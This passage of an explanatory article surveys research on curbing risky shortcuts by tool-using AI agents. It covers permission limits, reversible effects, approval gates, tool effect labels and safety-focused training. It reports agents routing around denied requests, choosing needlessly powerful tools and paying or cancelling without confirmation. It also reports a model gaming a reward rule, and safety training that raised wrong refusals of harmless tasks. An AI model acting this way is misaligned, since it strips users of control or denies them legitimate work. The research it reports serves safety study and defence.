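**Withholding a tool** removes it from the options the agent compares. If the agent has only the archive tool, no bonus or penalty can make bulk deletion score best. But the reward still favors making fewer calls, and the agent may find another way to delete files in bulk, such as a command line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permission requests, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a user denies a request.

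**Narrowing a tool's permissions** limits the damage one call can do. For example, a deletion tool might accept only files the requester owns. The colleague's contract is then safe, but the agent still saves three calls by deleting the requester's own files without looking. Several systems enforce such rules, including Progent, which applies a policy to each tool call, and AgenTRIM, which restricts the tools an agent can see at each step. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* that enforcement limits what an agent may do but doesn't change its choice within those limits.

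Models often choose a more powerful tool than the task needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job, but the first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Six of the models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in over 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in under 10%, but the errors clearly affected its choices. It went straight to a powerful tool in 5 tasks, switched to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35.

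Parkinson and colleagues ran the same tasks with each tool's privilege shown in its description, as a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level first. The largest drop in early use of powerful tools from the labels alone came in Qwen3.5-397B:

| Qwen3.5-397B | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
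|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege shown | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With the labels alone, the model usually tried all three ordinary tools and then used a powerful one, although a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. Even with both kinds of help, it used a powerful tool in two fifths of the tasks. No task needed a powerful tool, so a designer could have withheld all three of them and every task could still have been completed.

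**Making effects reversible** reduces the harm the shortcut does to the user. Suppose the deletion tool moves files to a bin, and restoring one reduces the value to the user by 0.1 instead of 5. The bulk deletion is then worth $1 - 0.01 - 0.08 \times 0.1 = 0.982$ to the user, more than the careful path's 0.96. The agent has the same incentive to skip the checks, but skipping them is now the right choice. This works only if somebody notices that the file is missing before the bin empties. A colleague who looks for the contract after three months cannot recover it from a bin that keeps files for 30 days. If the reward depends on free space, the agent also has a reason to empty the bin itself. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

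**Requiring approval** before an irreversible call lets a person block it, but doesn't give the agent a reason to check first. Suppose the user always spots a harmful deletion. An agent that proposes the bulk deletion without checking scores 0.95 in the 92% of episodes in which the user approves. In the rest, it takes the careful path after the user refuses, making five calls in total and scoring 0.75. It averages 0.934, compared with 0.80 for checking first. No files are lost, but the user has to check in every episode, and if they stop checking carefully, the harm rate goes back up to 8%.

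### Labelling what each tool does

An approval rule needs a list of the calls it applies to. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, label every tool with one of four effects, each of which implies a rule:

| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes from its inputs alone | Work out next Friday's date | Skip it if the answer is already known |
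| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that the agent can correct later | Move a meeting | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete a meeting, send an email, pay | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

Whether a tool counts as destructive depends on its consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. Each tool's labels also list which data it reads and writes, and whether repeating a call would duplicate its effect. With these labels, a program can replay an agent's calls and find every broken rule without a language model's judgment.

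Kovalenko and Redchych then trained small models to follow the rules. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, so there was no reward and no penalty per call. The examples came from an office assistant with 18 tools, mixed with public data on tool use. To test whether the habits carried over, they mainly used an online shop with 17 tools that never appeared in training. All models received the rules in their prompts, including the rule about confirming irreversible actions.

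In the office, the untrained Qwen3-4B made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks. An early trained version made none. The results in the shop were different:

| Qwen3-4B | Office tasks completed | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls, 547 shop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.6% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on worked examples | 99.2% | 82.6% | 24 |
| The same, with effects shown and some tools renamed | 99.2% | 83.9% | 19 |
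| The same, plus examples of declining when a tool is missing | 99.6% | 77.9% | 42 |
| The same, plus examples of declining when a tool nearly fits | 99.0% | 73.9% | 64 |

Training made the model better at shopping but more than tripled the payments, cancellations and refunds it made without asking. Its success rate at buying an item fell from 75% to between 21% and 39%, depending on the version of the training data, mostly because it paid before the user had agreed.

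The researchers' explanation is that the model saw each tool's name, description and inputs, but never the labels. In the office examples, the rules "confirm before a destructive call" and "confirm before calling the tools for deleting meetings and sending email" produce identical behaviour, so nothing in them favoured the general rule. The shop's tool for placing an order has a different name, so the narrower rule does not cover it. *Spurious Tool Use* describes cues that misled an agent in the same way.

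To test this, Kovalenko and Redchych wrote the effects into the tool descriptions and gave the office tools other names in a third of the office examples. The model then confirmed first in 50% of purchases, up from 32%, but the overall fall from 24 unconfirmed calls to 19 could be chance. They suspect that two sets of alternative names were too few. The explanation based on tool names is plausible but incomplete, because the examples of a tool that nearly fits came from public data unrelated to the office tools' names, yet they raised the number of unconfirmed calls to 64. Kovalenko and Redchych think these examples made the model better at deciding whether to call a tool but worse at confirming first.

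Three other small models, two of them from different families, showed the same pattern. They made 1 or 2 unconfirmed calls before training and 6 to 45 after. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the untrained versions completed only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks and had few chances to do damage.

The labels are probably more useful to the software around the model than to the model. A program that blocked every call labeled destructive until the user agreed would have stopped all 24. It would need labels from a trusted source. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive, but the specification calls these marks hints and tells developers not to rely on them for security.

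### Training an agent to check or refuse

Three other projects use reinforcement learning to teach caution, which makes the limit part of the reward again. They differ in who or what decides whether an action was safe.

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* uses fixed rules to set the reward. The agent earns 1 if it calls a tool directly for a harmless request, refuses a malicious request without calling a tool, or asks for confirmation of a sensitive request and obeys the answer. Any other behaviour or a malformed response earns 0. The simulated user answers yes or no at random, so the agent learns to ask and obey but gains nothing by explaining what the user stands to lose.

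On the project's own tests, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly handled 99.9% of malicious requests, up from 0.9%, and 97.3% of sensitive ones, up from 0%. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 99.2% and 86.2%. But accuracy on live requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of everyday tool use, fell from 75.2% to 54.7% for the smaller model and from 74.8% to 42.2% for the larger. These figures don't separate wrongly refused requests from other mistakes. Both models improved on the project's own harmless tasks, so they seem to have learned to recognize harmless requests like those in training and lost some ability elsewhere.

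*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent on its choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, and the safety and helpfulness of its final answer. Another language model writes a checklist for each task, and fixed programs check nearly every item. The reward is a weighted average of the four scores, and the weights depend on the task. Helpfulness has a weight of 0 on harmful tasks and 3 on harmless ones, where the other three scores have a weight of 0.5 each.

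RUBAS lowered Qwen3-8B's average risk over four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%. A version of the rule-based reward from *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* lowered it only to 24.2%. RUBAS also reduced accuracy on BFCL from 83.7% to 79.5%, a measure that again counts refusals together with other errors. In an example from the RUBAS paper that resembles the shared drive case, a user asked the agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the models trained by other methods deleted files, while the RUBAS model asked for confirmation.

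MOSAIC, which Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, describe, gives the agent an optional block for safety reasoning and a separate tool for refusing. A language model compares four attempts at each task in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt gets a point for each comparison it wins and half a point for a tie, up to 3. Unlike the other two projects, this one reports wrongly refused tasks directly, on a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with harmless versions:

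| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before | After | Harmless tasks refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 87% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 89% | 13% | 23% |
| Phi-4 | 94% | 88% | 43% | 19% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98% | 98% | 34% | 39% |

Phi-4 became more willing to act on both kinds of task. Qwen3-4B's correct refusals rose by 3 points, but its wrong refusals rose by 10. In Qwen2.5-7B, the benchmark's harm score fell from 0.18 to 0.09, but it ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 over six repeats of the same training, so small differences in the table may be noise.

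MOSAIC's reward also contains shaping terms for format and length. It adds up to 2 points for correct format and deducts $(L - 400)/400$ for a turn of $L$ tokens when $L$ exceeds 400. An 800-token turn loses a full point, which equals the difference between winning and losing one of the three comparisons. A careful safety check also uses tokens. When the judge rates all four attempts as equal, only format and length separate them, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in length into a strong signal. The share of tied comparisons rose from about half to three quarters during training. Qwen3-4B's turns on harmless tasks shrank from 1,172 tokens to 262, and it used the safety block in only 0.1% of turns, although it kept some safety reasoning in its ordinary reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues didn't train a model without the length penalty, so its effect on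 checking is unknown.

Teaching an agent to refuse harmful requests may do little in the shared drive case, where the request is innocent and the danger lies in how the agent carries it out. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested this with AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful tasks. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on a benchmark of such tasks rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but it also chose needlessly powerful tools more often, with that rate rising from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training the agent directly on tool choice worked better. The researchers used worked examples followed by reinforcement learning (GRPO), giving the highest reward for finishing with ordinary tools and the heaviest penalty for using a powerful one first. This lowered the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose needlessly powerful tools from 64.9% to 27.0%.

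### Unknown harms, tired users and biased judges

A designer can't forbid a harm that nobody has thought of. Replaying old conversations with a new model, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, can reveal some of these harms in advance. Limits based on a tool's effects need less foresight than a list of harms, because a rule about irreversible calls protects the contract even if the designer never considered contracts. Somebody still has to classify the tools, and people disagree about how to classify them. When an independent rater classified 150 of Parkinson and colleagues' tools, 82% of the classes matched, and the rater considered most of the mismatched tools more powerful.

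Earlier research tried to avoid such lists by penalising side effects in general. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* proposes deducting reward when an agent makes states of the world unreachable. Kovalenko and Redchych also cite work by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) in which an agent learns from the order of events which actions it can undo. Deleting the only copy of a contract would incur a side-effect penalty even if nobody had listed contracts. But deleting a worthless file that has no backup would also incur one, even though the user asked for that deletion. Somebody must also choose the size of the penalty, so the agent can still weigh it against saved calls.

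People tire of reviewing approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. Of those 105, 80 involved automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests, so a long record of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than trust. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that some of them supervise the agent by means other than approval requests.

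The obvious remedy is for the agent to request approval less often and give more information each time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox, an isolated area that software keeps the agent from leaving, cut requests by 84%. Automatic approval is only as safe as the sandbox's settings. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that each request show whether the user could recover from the action. On the shared drive, one request listing the three files that have no backup would be far easier to judge than forty requests to delete a file.

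The objection to learned safety judges is harder to answer, because a judge's verdict is one more proxy reward. Agarwal and colleagues found that their judge favoured one position in the pairs it compared, and they warn that the trained agent inherits the judge's preferences. Fixed rules have gaps too. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* reports that when tool calls on malicious requests were penalised, the model still tried to invoke tools without writing the marker that the rule looked for, and the researchers had to add a classifier for genuine refusals. Loye and colleagues deduct 0.6 for an empty reasoning trace, because an agent might otherwise skip its reasoning to meet the safety criteria more easily. They also recommend keeping human confirmation for high-impact actions. If software blocks every irreversible deletion until the user agrees, an agent that has learned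 to please the judge can still waste the user's time, but it can't delete the contract without the user's agreement.
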